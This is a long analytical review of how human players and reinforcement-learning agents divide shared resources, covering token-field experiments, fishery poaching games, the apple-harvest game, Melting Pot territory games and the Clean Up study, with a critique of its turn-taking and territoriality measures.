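Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, let players talk face to face about how to harvest a field that remained open to everyone. TURFs are territorial use rights in fisheries, which give a community or group of fishers the right to manage its own area and keep others out. Without communication, players quickly emptied the field. Groups that talked found various ways to divide the space and slow the harvest.

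Some of the players had taken part in an earlier experiment with private plots. They made more effective rules, but they copied the plots they already knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to reach the same level of resource use, and their rules were more varied. The researchers knew which players had seen private plots before, whereas Waring and Acheson could only infer that fishers in Maine had copied territorial customs from other gangs.

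The layout of the territories is clearest in the experiment Janssen reported in 2013, with 115 students in 23 groups. (The paper's breakdown by treatment lists only 22 groups.) Players split the field into five equal parts, one in each corner and one in the middle. Each part would have about 168 squares and start with about 42 tokens.

These groups also used rules about time. Some agreed not to harvest at the beginning, and most agreed to go "crazy" in the last 30 seconds and collect every token left on the screen. A group could follow these rules and still harvest in separate areas. Most groups also discussed leaving isolated tokens alone, because a token with empty squares around it can seed new ones.

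The 2013 paper does not report how many groups divided the field, but *Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024) does. In that study, 288 students played in 72 groups of four, on a field of 26 by 26 squares that started with 169 tokens. Ninety-six per cent of the groups agreed on some way to conserve the tokens. In 21 groups (29 per cent), the final agreement was to harvest slowly and keep to private areas.

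The most common agreement, made by 32 groups (44 per cent), was to harvest in a checkerboard pattern. If players leave a token on every other square, each empty square away from the edge touches four tokens and has a 0.5 per cent chance of regrowth each second under the 2010 formula. Players can follow this rule without dividing the field among themselves or taking turns.

The figure for private areas may be too low, because the researchers ranked agreements by complexity and put checkerboard harvesting at the top. A group that harvested in a checkerboard pattern within private areas may have been counted only as a checkerboard group. The researchers also had no category for rotation, so the results can't show whether any group took turns.

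Agreements helped. Among the 50 groups that began without chat, the median harvest rose from 211 tokens to 378 once they could talk, out of a possible total of about 548. Punishment also worked better when players had discussed it. The nine groups that agreed to punish rule-breakers jointly had a median harvest of 428.5 tokens in the last round with chat, the highest for any approach to enforcement.

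### Agreements that players could not check

Janssen's 2013 experiment also tested how much these agreements depended on players seeing one another. Some groups saw the whole field, while in others each player saw only the tokens and players within six squares, an area of about 113 squares, or 13 per cent of the field.

Before anyone had talked, limited vision seemed to help. In the first period, groups with limited vision emptied the field more slowly and collected more tokens. Janssen thinks this is because many people hold back as long as they believe others are doing the same, and players with limited vision took longer to notice that some weren't holding back.

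The advantage did not last. Over the periods without chat, harvests fell by about 30 tokens a period with limited vision but did not fall significantly with full vision. Over the periods with chat, harvests rose by about 20 tokens a period with limited vision and 52 with full vision.

Players with limited vision made the same kinds of agreements as the others but followed them less closely. When nobody else was within six squares, they were more willing to take tokens with few neighbours, which most groups had discussed leaving alone.

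Janssen saw no difference in the types of rule that groups made, although territories might seem well suited to these conditions. A fifth of the field is roughly 13 by 13 squares, so a player in the centre of a square patch that size could see to the middle of each side. Players with their own patch would also have less reason to care how fast others were harvesting elsewhere. One possible reason for the lack of difference is the rush at the end. If players crossed borders in the last 30 seconds, anyone who had looked after a patch could lose much of it to someone who had already stripped their own.

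At the start of the period, a few groups gathered in the middle of the field, where they could see one another and check that everyone was waiting. Farmers who share a canal get similar assurance when they meet at the gate.

Free chat mattered more than full vision. In the 2014 study, harvests in the five groups with both rose from 264 tokens in their last period without chat to 520 in their third period with it, or 78 per cent of the estimated optimum. Groups sent about 50 messages a period when chat was free, but only about 10 when typing took time from harvesting, and their harvests then improved significantly less. Janssen and colleagues found that this limit on chat did more harm than limited vision. Groups did worst under both limits, when players could send messages only to people within six squares.

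### A fishery divided between two groups

Dividing a resource can also make its users worse off. In an experiment in *TURF Wars* (Brozyna and Walsh, 2019), 108 students took tokens from shared accounts that represented fisheries. Some played in groups of six with one account. Others played in two groups of three, each with its own account, but could illegally take tokens from the other group's account. The researchers imposed the division, and the game had no map or regrowth.

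A token's value depended on how many tokens players took in total. The figures in the paper imply that in a divided fishery, each token was worth 15 experimental dollars minus a quarter of the total taken from that account. If all three members of a group took 10 tokens from their group's account, each token was worth 15 − 30/4 = 7.5 and everyone earned 75, the best result for the whole fishery.

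Suppose one player in the other group then poached 10 tokens. The total taken from the account would rise to 40 and the value of a token would fall to 5. The poacher would gain 50 and each of the three owners would lose 25, but the poacher's own group would lose nothing.

Under the researchers' rules, a poacher had a 10 per cent chance of losing a quarter of that period's profits. For a player earning 75 at home and 50 from poaching, the expected fine was about 3. In half of the rounds, groups could chat and vote on their own limits and level of surveillance. Divided groups chose a 19 per cent chance of detection on average, still far too low to make poaching unprofitable.

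Purely selfish players would have taken 17.14 tokens each whether or not the fishery was divided. Players in united fisheries held back more than those in divided ones, taking 13.99 tokens on average and earning 54.69 a period. Players in divided fisheries took 11.31 tokens from their own account and poached 5.5 from the other, and they earned 34.41, or 37 per cent less.

Brozyna and Walsh attribute the difference to people's tendency to favour their own group, even when membership is arbitrary. Divided players could chat only within their own group, which might have contributed to the poaching. But in rounds where nobody could chat, the researchers estimate that players in united fisheries still earned about 17 more per period.

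Poaching made up about a third of the harvest in the divided fishery, but theft only about 6 per cent in the private-plot game. The penalties differed, since the private-plot game checked each stolen token separately and fined repeat offenders more heavily. Distance probably mattered too, because a thief on the grid had to travel into a neighbour's plot and rarely went far, while a poacher in the divided fishery could reach the other group's whole stock without moving.

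## Learning agents that came to defend territory

The students who divided the token field agreed to do so by talking. Perolat and colleagues were the first to use deep reinforcement learning to study whether programs that cannot talk could form territories by trial and error. In this method, each program learns through a neural network. Their agents could remove rivals from the field for a short time by shooting them, and some did this to take over an area. Later researchers have built games specifically to study territory, but the agents in them have not always learned to defend it.

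### The apple game

Agents move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they pick. A new apple can grow where the old one stood, and the chance of this at each step depends on how many apples are within two squares.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
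| 0 | 0 | never |

Suppose five apples form a plus sign, with no others nearby, so that each is within two squares of the other four. If three are left, each of the two empty squares has a 5 per cent chance of growing an apple on each step, so the patch yields about one apple every ten steps. If only two are left, it yields about one every 33 steps. An agent with the patch to itself could always leave three apples and collect about 100 in an episode of 1,000 steps. If it stripped the patch instead, it would get only five, because nothing would grow there until the next episode.

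As in the lake example, an agent has little reason to spare apples that its neighbours are about to take.

An agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. The beam is five squares wide and removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Nobody gains or loses points directly from a hit, but the shooter spends time aiming and the victim can't harvest while it is removed. In the token game, a punished player lost tokens but stayed on the field.

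Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It appears blue in its own view and every rival appears red, so it can't tell its rivals apart. Its policy depends only on what it sees at that moment, and the screen shows no clock, so it has almost no way to time turns. The experiments can therefore show whether territories arise, but not whether learning agents would favour them over taking turns if both were possible.

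Each agent learned separately through Q-learning and chose its actions with an epsilon-greedy rule, where epsilon is the probability of acting at random. Epsilon fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. At 1.0, all eight actions are equally likely, so an agent fires its beam about 125 times in a 1,000-step episode. At 0.1, it fires at random about once in 80 steps. When Perolat and colleagues put a single agent on a small map, it learned to harvest almost as well as possible without exhausting the apples.

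### Four measures of a group

With several agents on the map, one agent's score is a poor guide to how the group is doing. Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for a group of N agents over T steps, where agent i collects Rᵢ apples. Suppose two agents, A and B, play for 1,000 steps. A collects 30 apples, at step 600 on average. B collects 10, at step 400 on average, and loses 100 steps to four hits from the beam.

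| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples per step for the whole group, ΣRᵢ / T | 0.04 |
| Equality | 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ\|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N ΣRᵢ) | 0.75 |
| Sustainability | Average step at which an agent collects its apples, averaged over agents | 500 |
| Peace | Average number of agents in play, (NT − steps lost to the beam) / T | 1.9 |

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 when every agent gets the same and 1/N when one of N agents gets everything. Sustainability is about 500 if agents harvest steadily for 1,000 steps, but less than 200 if they strip the map in the first 200.

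### Collapse and recovery

On a large open map, training went through three phases. Apples remained plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents began by wandering at random and picking any apples they came across, and the group's harvest was already close to its eventual peak. They then learned to head for dense patches. They soon stopped shooting because it brought them no benefit while apples were plentiful.

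From about episode 900, the agents harvested so well that the apples could not recover. They emptied the map by about step 500 of each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

The recovery began around episode 1,500. When few apples are left, an agent that shoots a rival can take the ones the rival would have eaten. The agents first learned to shoot when apples were scarce, and later did so even when apples were more abundant. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

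Perolat and colleagues explain that shooting reduced the number of agents harvesting at any time. If each of twelve agents was hit after an average of 50 steps of play, four would be absent at any moment, leaving eight to pick apples. No agent had to hold back for the sake of the others. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, which supports this explanation.

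The agents were not taking turns, because no schedule determined who sat out, and an unlucky agent could miss several periods in a row. The recovery alone is weak evidence that they had divided the space, since fighting in the middle of an open field would have reduced the number of active agents just as well.

### One armed agent

Perolat and colleagues found better evidence for territory in a second experiment, where only one of twelve agents could use the beam. Across several repetitions, the armed agents kept to a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. In one typical episode, the armed agent kept the others out of a region in the lower left corner.

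The armed agent generally kept the stock healthy inside its territory. The eleven unarmed agents had most of the map and used up the stock there.

Only one agent had an area of its own, so the division of space was very uneven. Perolat and colleagues write that they had to give one agent an advantage for it to have a chance of excluding the rest. Lobster gangs in Maine have no such advantage, since intruders can cut the defenders' trap lines just as defenders can cut theirs.

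### Walls and inequality

Walls can also give an agent an advantage, even when every agent is armed. Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam and compared three maps with identical apples. Each walled region had one entrance on the first map and three on the second, while the third map had no interior walls. A fourth map also had single entrances, but apples in one of its four regions grew closer together and therefore regrew faster.

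Rewards were more unequal on the maps where agents could exclude one another more easily. To find out whether the same agent stayed ahead, the researchers identified the most successful agent in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its rewards for the rest of training. On the map with single entrances and similar regions, the other agents took a long time to catch up with it, and on the map with one richer region they never did. Its early lead did not last on the maps with extra entrances or no walls.

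The layout accounts for some of this inequality because it had only four regions for twelve agents. If four agents each held an equally rich region and the other eight got nothing, equality would be 0.33. None of the maps had a separate region for every agent, so the experiment doesn't show that territories must be unequal.

People have divided space more evenly than these agents. In *Beyond the Matrix*, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) contrast the agents with the laboratory players who agreed to split the field equally. An agent with a beam could keep whatever space it could defend, without anyone's agreement.

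### A choice that is good for each and bad for all

Perolat and colleagues also examined whether an agent would do better if it stopped shooting. They treated using the beam as a single choice for the whole game, and simulated groups with different numbers of users and non-users.

After 3,000 episodes of training, agents that used the beam collected more than those that didn't, whatever the mix of the two. Using the beam was therefore the dominant choice, and in equilibrium every agent would use it. But the average harvest across all agents was highest when seven of them did not use it.

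Although the beam helps to save the apples, it also creates a new dilemma. The group would gain if some agents gave up the beam, but each of those agents would lose by doing so. When more than five agents already went without the beam, one more giving it up raised the harvest of those still using it and lowered the harvest of those without it.

### Why these agents could learn to exclude others

An agent that shoots a rival benefits immediately, without anyone's cooperation. Firing is also a single action that an untrained agent often tries at random, so it has many chances to learn that a well-timed shot leaves it with more apples.

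An agent that drives off a rival gets its reward while the rival is away. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Perolat and colleagues used, an apple picked 25 steps from now counts for 78 per cent of one picked immediately. Leaving apples unpicked so that more grow brings a reward much more slowly when few are left, and another agent may pick the new ones.

Each further step towards a territory can also benefit the agent. Hertz and colleagues report that agents with the beam learned to deter others from coming close. An agent that has driven its rivals away is in much the same position as the single agent on the small map, which learned to harvest sustainably. It doesn't need to remember who intruded before or tell one intruder from another, because it can shoot any red square that approaches.

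Random exploration would rarely produce a division of space that benefits agents only once they all respect it, so the apple game provides limited evidence about peaceful territories.

### Agents that stayed in the collapse

Even with the beam, exclusion does not always prevent the apples from running out. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) returned to the apple game in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, using the same four measures. With Q-learning, they reproduced both the collapse and the recovery in a single run. They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a now more common method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Their PPO agents stripped the map of apples and never recovered, even with long training and different settings.

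Caftory and colleagues suspect that this happens because the two methods learn from different experience. The Q-learners store past experience, including episodes from before the collapse, whereas PPO learns only from what its current policy has just produced. Once every agent is greedy, a PPO learner gets little experience of anything else. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and one successful run of Q-learning is not much to compare with.

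Walls did not solve the problem for PPO agents either. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a collection of test games that includes three versions of the apple game. Commons Harvest: Open has no rooms. In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples are in rooms that a single agent can defend. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, each room takes two agents to defend, so each agent has to rely on a partner to help guard the room and not overharvest inside it.

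In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt these games to run faster and trained PPO agents on them. They also varied the weight each agent gave to the others' rewards. At a weight of 0, an agent learns only from its own apples, while at 1, another agent's apple counts as much as its own. The table shows the average returns.

| Weight on another agent's reward | Open | Closed | Partnership |
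|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 | 342 |

Purely selfish agents did almost as badly with rooms as without them and left an average of fewer than two apples on the map. But at a weight of 0.25, returns in the closed rooms were more than double those of selfish agents, while returns in the open field barely changed. Rooms therefore reduced how much the agents had to share to harvest sustainably, but did not remove the need to share.

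Guo and colleagues also mixed selfish agents with cooperative ones. One selfish agent was enough to do severe damage in the open field, but it took more than one in the closed version, because an agent that has emptied one room has to find the entrance to the other. The walls and the distance provide this protection even if no agent guards the entrance.

It is hard to say exactly why Perolat's agents learned to exclude others and these did not. The two studies used different learning methods and maps. In their main training runs, Guo and colleagues also used one neural network for all the agents. This speeds up training but pushes agents towards uniform behaviour, which may have made it harder for any of them to become a guard.

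### Games about claiming space

Melting Pot also has two games in which agents earn rewards by owning parts of the map. In Territory: Open, nine agents claim resource blocks by touching them or colouring them with a claiming beam. A block becomes active 100 steps after an agent claims it, and then has a 1 per cent chance each step of giving its owner a reward of 1. Territory: Rooms has the same rules, but each agent starts in its own room, so an obvious way to divide the map is for each agent to keep the room it starts in.

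In these games, an agent hit by the zapping beam is out for the rest of the episode, and its blocks become unclaimed. Two zaps permanently destroy any block, including one that forms part of a wall between rooms.

Suppose two neighbours each own ten active blocks with 900 steps left. If they leave each other alone, each can expect another 90 points. If one eliminates the other and immediately claims its blocks, the winner gets about 80 extra points after the 100-step delay, and the loser misses out on its 90. Ignoring the time and damage of a fight, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 53 per cent, which it might well be for an agent that can surprise its neighbour.

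Invasions can also spread. Leibo and colleagues explain that when an agent invades another room, it leaves its own undefended, so it becomes rational for a neighbour to move in.

In these games, agents can divide space but cannot overharvest. A block keeps yielding reward for as long as its owner holds it, so agents have no stock to conserve and could divide the map perfectly without learning restraint. Leibo and colleagues score agents by their average reward when they play with unfamiliar partners, which does not directly measure how peacefully they divide the map.

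In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), other researchers use the same map, Territory: Rooms, for a race between two agents to claim the first resource. In one version, the winner gets 1 point, the loser gets −1, and later claims count for nothing. The agents have no reason to settle on a division because the contest ends with the first claim.

### Boundaries passed from agent to agent

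In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) bring back the renewable stock and let rules about boundaries evolve. Agents inherit rules, sometimes imitate others, and sometimes change a rule at random, rather than learning by reinforcement. Agents whose rules work badly tend to die out. Waring also co-wrote the study of lobster territories in Maine.

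Each agent occupies one square of a grid, carries a coloured group marker and follows one of three rules about its neighbours:

- **Open:** it attacks nobody.
- **Common:** it attacks neighbours with a different marker.
- **Private:** it attacks any neighbour.

Both agents use energy when they fight, and the loser also loses body mass, which can kill it. The winner can then move into the empty square or place offspring there. Separate rules determine which others an agent lets share its harvest and whether it monitors them. Some agents never take more than the largest harvest the stock can sustain, while others take as much as they physically can.

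Zandee and colleagues ran two versions of the model. In one, each square had its own stock, and an agent could harvest only from its own square and from neighbours who shared theirs. Unrestrained agents had an advantage over restrained ones within a group, but groups with more restraint did better against other groups, and this second effect was stronger. Restrained harvesters survived, and rules that limited access and monitored users became dominant.

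In the other version, all agents drew on a single global stock. Agents could still attack their neighbours, and all other settings were the same, but the resource and the population always collapsed. Driving a rival off a square protected none of the food, because the rival's group could keep harvesting the same stock from anywhere else on the map.

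## Clean Up: the experiment with people and trained agents

Players in Clean Up compete over a harvest, as in the apple game, but they also have a chore to divide. Apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and nobody can clean the river and pick apples at the same time. The five players could each look after a stretch of river, or they could take turns cleaning. Hughes and colleagues published the experiment in 2025, but a 2021 paper had already presented the same data. The later paper keeps the methods and results but changes the interpretation, so this report counts the two as one piece of evidence.

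### How the river feeds the orchard

The game is played on a 23-by-16 grid, with a river in one part and an orchard in another. Pollution appears in the river at random but at a steady average rate. To remove it, a player must walk to the river and aim a cleaning tool, which takes time and some skill. One player would need a long time to clean the whole river because more pollution keeps arriving.

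The chance that an apple grows back on a given step depends on F, the fraction of the river that is polluted:

chance = P × (D − F) / (D − A)

The chance of growth stays at its maximum, P, as long as F is no higher than A. When F reaches D, growth stops and pollution stops accumulating. People and agents react at different speeds, so Hughes and colleagues used different settings for them. For people, P was 6.7 per cent, A was 0.3 and D was 0.6. For agents, P was 3 per cent, A was 0 and D was 0.32.

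| Share of the river polluted | Chance of regrowth each step, people | Chance of regrowth each step, agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| 15% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| 45% | 3.4% | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

People could therefore let pollution fill almost a third of the river before they lost any apples, whereas any pollution slowed apple growth for the agents.

The formula does not include the number of apples left in the orchard. So a player can strip the orchard without doing lasting harm, unlike in the apple game, and the group can ruin it only by neglecting the river. Because the players face a provision problem, the experiment provides little evidence about how people or agents would share a limited catch.

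### What a cleaner gives up

To check that the game posed a real dilemma for people, Hughes and colleagues counted players as cleaners if they cleaned on at least 76 steps of an episode. The table shows how many apples players collected on average.

| | All four others cleaned | None of the others cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cleaned** | 372 | 150 |
| **Player did not clean** | 466 | 110 |

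On average, a player did best by staying in the orchard while the others cleaned. But if nobody else cleaned, cleaning alone was better than leaving the work undone. Clean Up as people played it therefore resembles the game of chicken, as does the upkeep of the two cultivators' dikes. However, these averages reflect what people chose to do, and someone who handled the controls well may have both cleaned more and picked more.

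Two regressions give a rough estimate of how the number of apples players collected varied with each step of cleaning. Within a group, each step a player cleaned beyond the group's average was associated with 0.97 fewer apples, relative to the average. Across groups, each extra step in the average was associated with 3.69 more apples per player. If one player cleans for one more step, the group's average rises by a fifth of a step, which corresponds to about 0.74 more apples per player. The cleaner loses about 0.78 apples relative to the average and so roughly breaks even, while each of the others gains about 0.93. If these correlations reflect cause and effect, cleaning for an extra step barely changed how many apples a person collected, but a person gained more when someone else cleaned.

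### The people

The 120 participants came from the psychology participant pool at University College London. After some tutorials, they played in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in the identifiable condition and seven in the anonymous condition, and half of the groups started with each condition. An episode lasted 2,000 steps, or about two minutes, so each person played for a little under half an hour. Participants earned half a penny per point on top of a base payment of £15.

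In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each player had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other players were all lavender, and each person saw only their own bar. People could still see somebody cleaning if that part of the map was in view, but could not easily tell who it was. Some of the map was out of view on 94 per cent of steps.

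In a questionnaire afterwards, 94 per cent of people said they had paid attention to the five bars, compared with 33 per cent for the single bar. People also reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.03 on a seven-point scale when they were and 1.82 when they were not.

This comparison changes two things at once, since players gained both colours and a record of everyone's work. In both conditions, a player could also spend 4 points to "ticket" another, who lost 40. The colours and bars make it easier to ticket the right person, so some people may have cleaned to avoid a fine rather than for their reputation. Hughes and colleagues did not vary the tickets, so the experiment can't separate the two motives.

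### The agents

Hughes and colleagues trained 120 independent learners for each condition, using an entropy bonus and a method that, like PPO, directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. Each agent saw the part of the map around it and received a measure of each player's recent cleaning. Its network also had a memory of earlier steps, so these agents, unlike Perolat's, could time their turns.

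Each agent trained for 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Every training episode used five agents drawn at random from the 120, so any two agents had little chance to settle, over many episodes, who would clean which end of the river. An agent could learn to prefer the same stretch every time, but it would often meet another with the same preference. The people kept the same four partners for all 14 episodes, so they had a better chance to establish territories.

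After training, Hughes and colleagues stopped the agents from learning and sorted each population into 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes, starting with a clean river and a full orchard, as the people had. Training episodes had started with an empty orchard and a river too polluted for anything to grow, so no agent could earn anything until somebody cleaned the river.

### A reward for keeping up with the others

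Most learning algorithms do not cooperate in Clean Up at all, according to Hughes and colleagues. An agent that learns only from its own apples has little reason to leave the orchard. Other researchers had got agents to clean by adding a further reward to the apples, for example by penalising an agent that earned much more than the rest. Those rewards do not depend on who did what, so anonymity should make no difference to them. Hughes and colleagues wanted a reward that it would affect, and chose one based on reputation:

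r = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's recent level of cleaning and c̄ is the group average. The first term penalises an agent that has cleaned less than average, and the second penalises one that has cleaned more. Each agent received its own α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for cleaning less than average is about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more by the same amount. The extra reward is at most zero, so an agent can lose points through its reputation but can earn them only from apples.

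On each step, the level c loses 3 per cent of its value, then goes up by 1 if the agent cleans. Credit for cleaning therefore halves in about 23 steps.

Suppose all five agents start from zero, and A cleans for 20 steps in a row while B, C, D and E pick apples. A's level is then 15.2 and the group's average is 3.0. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, A is 12.2 above the average and loses 0.18 × 12.2 = 2.2 on that step, while each of the others is 3.0 below it and loses 2.7 × 3.0 = 8.2. If B takes over for the next 23 steps, A's level falls to 7.5 and B's rises to 16.8. The average is then 4.9, so A and B are both above it, while C, D and E each lose 13.1 a step.

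The agents that have not cleaned lately have the strongest incentive to clean next. The reward discourages leaving all the cleaning to one agent, which somewhat favours rotation. But it doesn't depend on where agents clean, so five agents that each cleaned their own stretch at the same time would have equal levels of cleaning and lose no reward.

It is unclear how strong this reward was in practice. Hughes and colleagues write that it was small compared with the reward from apples by the end of training, and that it only nudged agents into discovering cleaning. But an agent in the identifiable condition earned only about 0.12 points a step, far less than the penalties in the example. Either the programs scaled the cleaning levels down, or the reward had a larger influence than the paper describes. The paper's statistical test does not settle this, because it shows only that the extra reward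 was lower than the reward from apples, and any penalty is lower than a positive harvest.

In the anonymous condition, the agents received the figures on cleaning with a lot of noise added. The extra reward depends on the same figures, so the noise weakened the incentive to keep up with the group, and the agents unsurprisingly cleaned less. How they organised the cleaning is a more interesting test, because the researchers did not specify it.

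### More cleaning and more apples

Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. The figures are averages for a whole group in one episode.

| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning, people | 396 | 337 |
| Steps spent cleaning, agents | 422 | 299 |
| Points earned, people | 1,227 | 982 |
| Points earned, agents | 604 | 339 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The people's scores cannot be compared directly with the agents', because the people's episodes were twice as long and their apples grew faster.

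In this game, anonymous people still cleaned 85 per cent as much as identifiable ones and earned 80 per cent as many points, so Hughes and colleagues put it too strongly when they write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. The agents depended more on being identifiable, earning only 56 per cent as many points when anonymous.

The people's returns did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition, whichever condition came first. They seem to have arrived with a way of sharing the work, or to have found one within the first few minutes, whereas the agents had to learn theirs from scratch.

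### Measuring turns

Hughes and colleagues measured turn-taking from the order in which players entered the river. Each entry gets a value that depends on how many other entries have occurred since the same player's last one:

| Entries by others in between | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 or more | 0 |

The turn-taking score is 1 minus the average value. If A, B, C, D and E keep entering in that order, four others always enter between one player's consecutive entries, and the score is 1. If A makes every entry, the score is 0. If A and B alternate perfectly while the rest stay in the orchard, the score is about 0.25, so it depends on how many players share the work as well as on how regularly they rotate.

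Among people, the average score was 0.62 in the identifiable condition and 0.58 in the anonymous one. Among agents, the averages were 0.75 and 0.56. Both differences are statistically significant, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that identifiable groups organised their cleaning by taking turns.

These comparisons do not show whether either score is higher than chance would produce. Suppose that nobody pays any attention to turns, and that each new entrant is equally likely to be any of the five players. The last entrant then has a 1 in 5 chance of being the next one too. The chance that exactly one other entry comes in between is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and for two and three entries it is 0.128 and 0.102. The average value of an entry is

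0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.102 × 0.25 = 0.41

and the expected score is 0.59. This baseline is a calculation from the published scoring rule, not a result from the paper, and it lies between the two human scores.

The right baseline for a real group may be higher or lower. If two players make 40 and 30 per cent of the entries and the other three make 10 per cent each, a random order gives about 0.50. A human group with that split and a score of 0.58 would be rotating more than chance predicts. Short sequences raise the baseline if a player's first entry, which has no earlier entry to compare with, is counted as following a long absence. Five equally active players who enter at random can then expect 0.63 over 20 entries and 0.66 over ten.

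Even the difference between the conditions need not reflect more orderly turns. The two human scores differ by only 0.04, while going from the uneven split to an equal one raises the expected score by 0.09 with the order still random. Being identifiable may have made people share the cleaning more evenly, and so more fairly, without making them rotate.

The agents' score of 0.75 in the identifiable condition is harder to attribute to chance. It is well above the baseline for equally active players, even with only ten entries, and uneven activity would lower that baseline further. These agents therefore entered the river in an order closer to a rotation than a random one. The anonymous agents' score of 0.56 is not evidence of rotation.

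A shuffle test would settle the matter for people. For each episode, a researcher would shuffle the order of the entries thousands of times, keeping the number made by each player fixed, and count how often the shuffled score matched or exceeded the real one. This would account for uneven activity and short sequences.

In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that results can be misleading without a random baseline. In their game, between two and ten learning agents repeatedly raced for a prize that paid in full only if a single agent reached it first. The agents' rewards often looked almost equal, with fairness scores above 0.9. But on all six measures of alternation that the researchers devised, the trained agents did worse than agents that acted at random, by up to 92 per cent.

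Another weakness of the scoring rule is that it records when players arrive but not when they leave. If all five players enter the river one after another, clean together, return to the orchard together and then repeat this in the same order, they score 1 even though nobody took a turn alone. If a player leaves the river briefly and returns, the rule may count two turns in a row, which lowers the score.

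### Measuring territories

To find out whether players divided the river, Hughes and colleagues borrowed a measure from ecology called beta diversity, which describes how much the mix of species differs between sites. They treated players as species and squares of the river as sites.

1. For every river square that anyone visited during the episode, count how many different players visited it. The average of these counts is α, which has nothing to do with the α in the reputation reward.
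2. Count how many different players entered the river at all. This number is γ.
3. Divide γ by α, then divide the result by γ or by the number of visited squares, whichever is smaller.

The group will almost always visit more squares than it has players, so the two γs cancel and the score is 1/α. If only one player ever uses each square, α is 1 and so is the score. If every square has had two visitors, the score is 0.5.

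Among people, territoriality averaged 0.36 in the identifiable condition and 0.42 in the anonymous one. Among agents, the averages were 0.42 and 0.58. Identifiable groups therefore overlapped more in the river, and these differences are also statistically significant.

The lowest score five players can get is 0.2, which occurs when all of them visit every square and α is 5. Hughes and colleagues, however, describe a score of 0 as the case where all the players' territories are identical. The most commonly used form of the index, according to R Documentation's *betadiver*, a manual page for the statistics software R, subtracts 1 from γ/α, so identical sites score 0. Subtracting 1 and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1 for five players would change the human scores to about 0.20 and 0.28, and the agents' to 0.28 and 0.48. The order of the conditions would stay the same, but the groups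 would look less territorial than they do in the published scores.

The other end of the scale causes more trouble. The following table applies both measures to some invented groups, over a long episode.

| What the players do | Turn-taking | Territoriality |
|---|---|---|
| One player does all the cleaning | 0 | 1 |
| Two players alternate, each covering the whole river | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Five players enter at random, each covering the whole river | 0.59 | 0.2 |
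| Five players rotate, each covering the whole river | 1 | 0.2 |
| Five players rotate, each keeping to a separate stretch | 1 | 1 |

A group with a single cleaner gets a perfect score for territoriality, although it has not divided anything. A group can also score 1 on both measures, as in the last row, so they are not opposites.

Fewer visits also make a group look more territorial. Marathe, Priyadarsanan and colleagues (2021) explain the same effect in ecology in *Gamma diversity and under-sampling together generate patterns in beta-diversity*. If researchers catch only a few animals at each site, the sites will appear to have different species even if all the animals come from the same pool.

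In Clean Up, extra cleaning could account for nearly all of the difference in territoriality score between the anonymous and identifiable conditions among people, and about two thirds of it among agents. If each of the five players visited a random 45 per cent of the river squares, the expected score would be about 0.42, which is the human score in the anonymous condition. Identifiable people cleaned for about 18 per cent more steps. If each player's coverage of the river grew by the same proportion, to 53 per cent, the expected score would fall to 0.37, close to the 0.36 that Hughes and colleagues measured. For the agents, the same calculation starts from a coverage of 28 per cent and a score of 0.58. Their cleaning rose by 41 per cent, which would lower the score to about 0.47, compared with a measured score of 0.42. These estimates are rough because players who clean for longer do not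 necessarily visit proportionally more squares.

Ecologists deal with this problem by comparing their data with shuffled versions. In *Beta diversity patterns reveal positive effects of farmland abandonment on moth communities*, researchers shuffled the species between sites 2,000 times, keeping the total for each species fixed, and compared the real differences between sites with the shuffled ones. For Clean Up, it would be better to keep the path and time of each trip to the river and randomly reassign the trips among the players, with each player keeping the same number of trips. This shuffle would work for both turns and territories. Shuffling single squares would not be quite right, because a player walks through neighbouring squares and so leaves a cluster of visits even without any attachment to the place.

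The successful groups, in which players were identifiable, still did not divide the river into separate parts for the length of an episode. A score of 0.36 means that nearly three of the five players had used a typical visited square. But the lower score is not good evidence that being identifiable made people less inclined to keep to their own places, because more cleaning alone could have lowered it.

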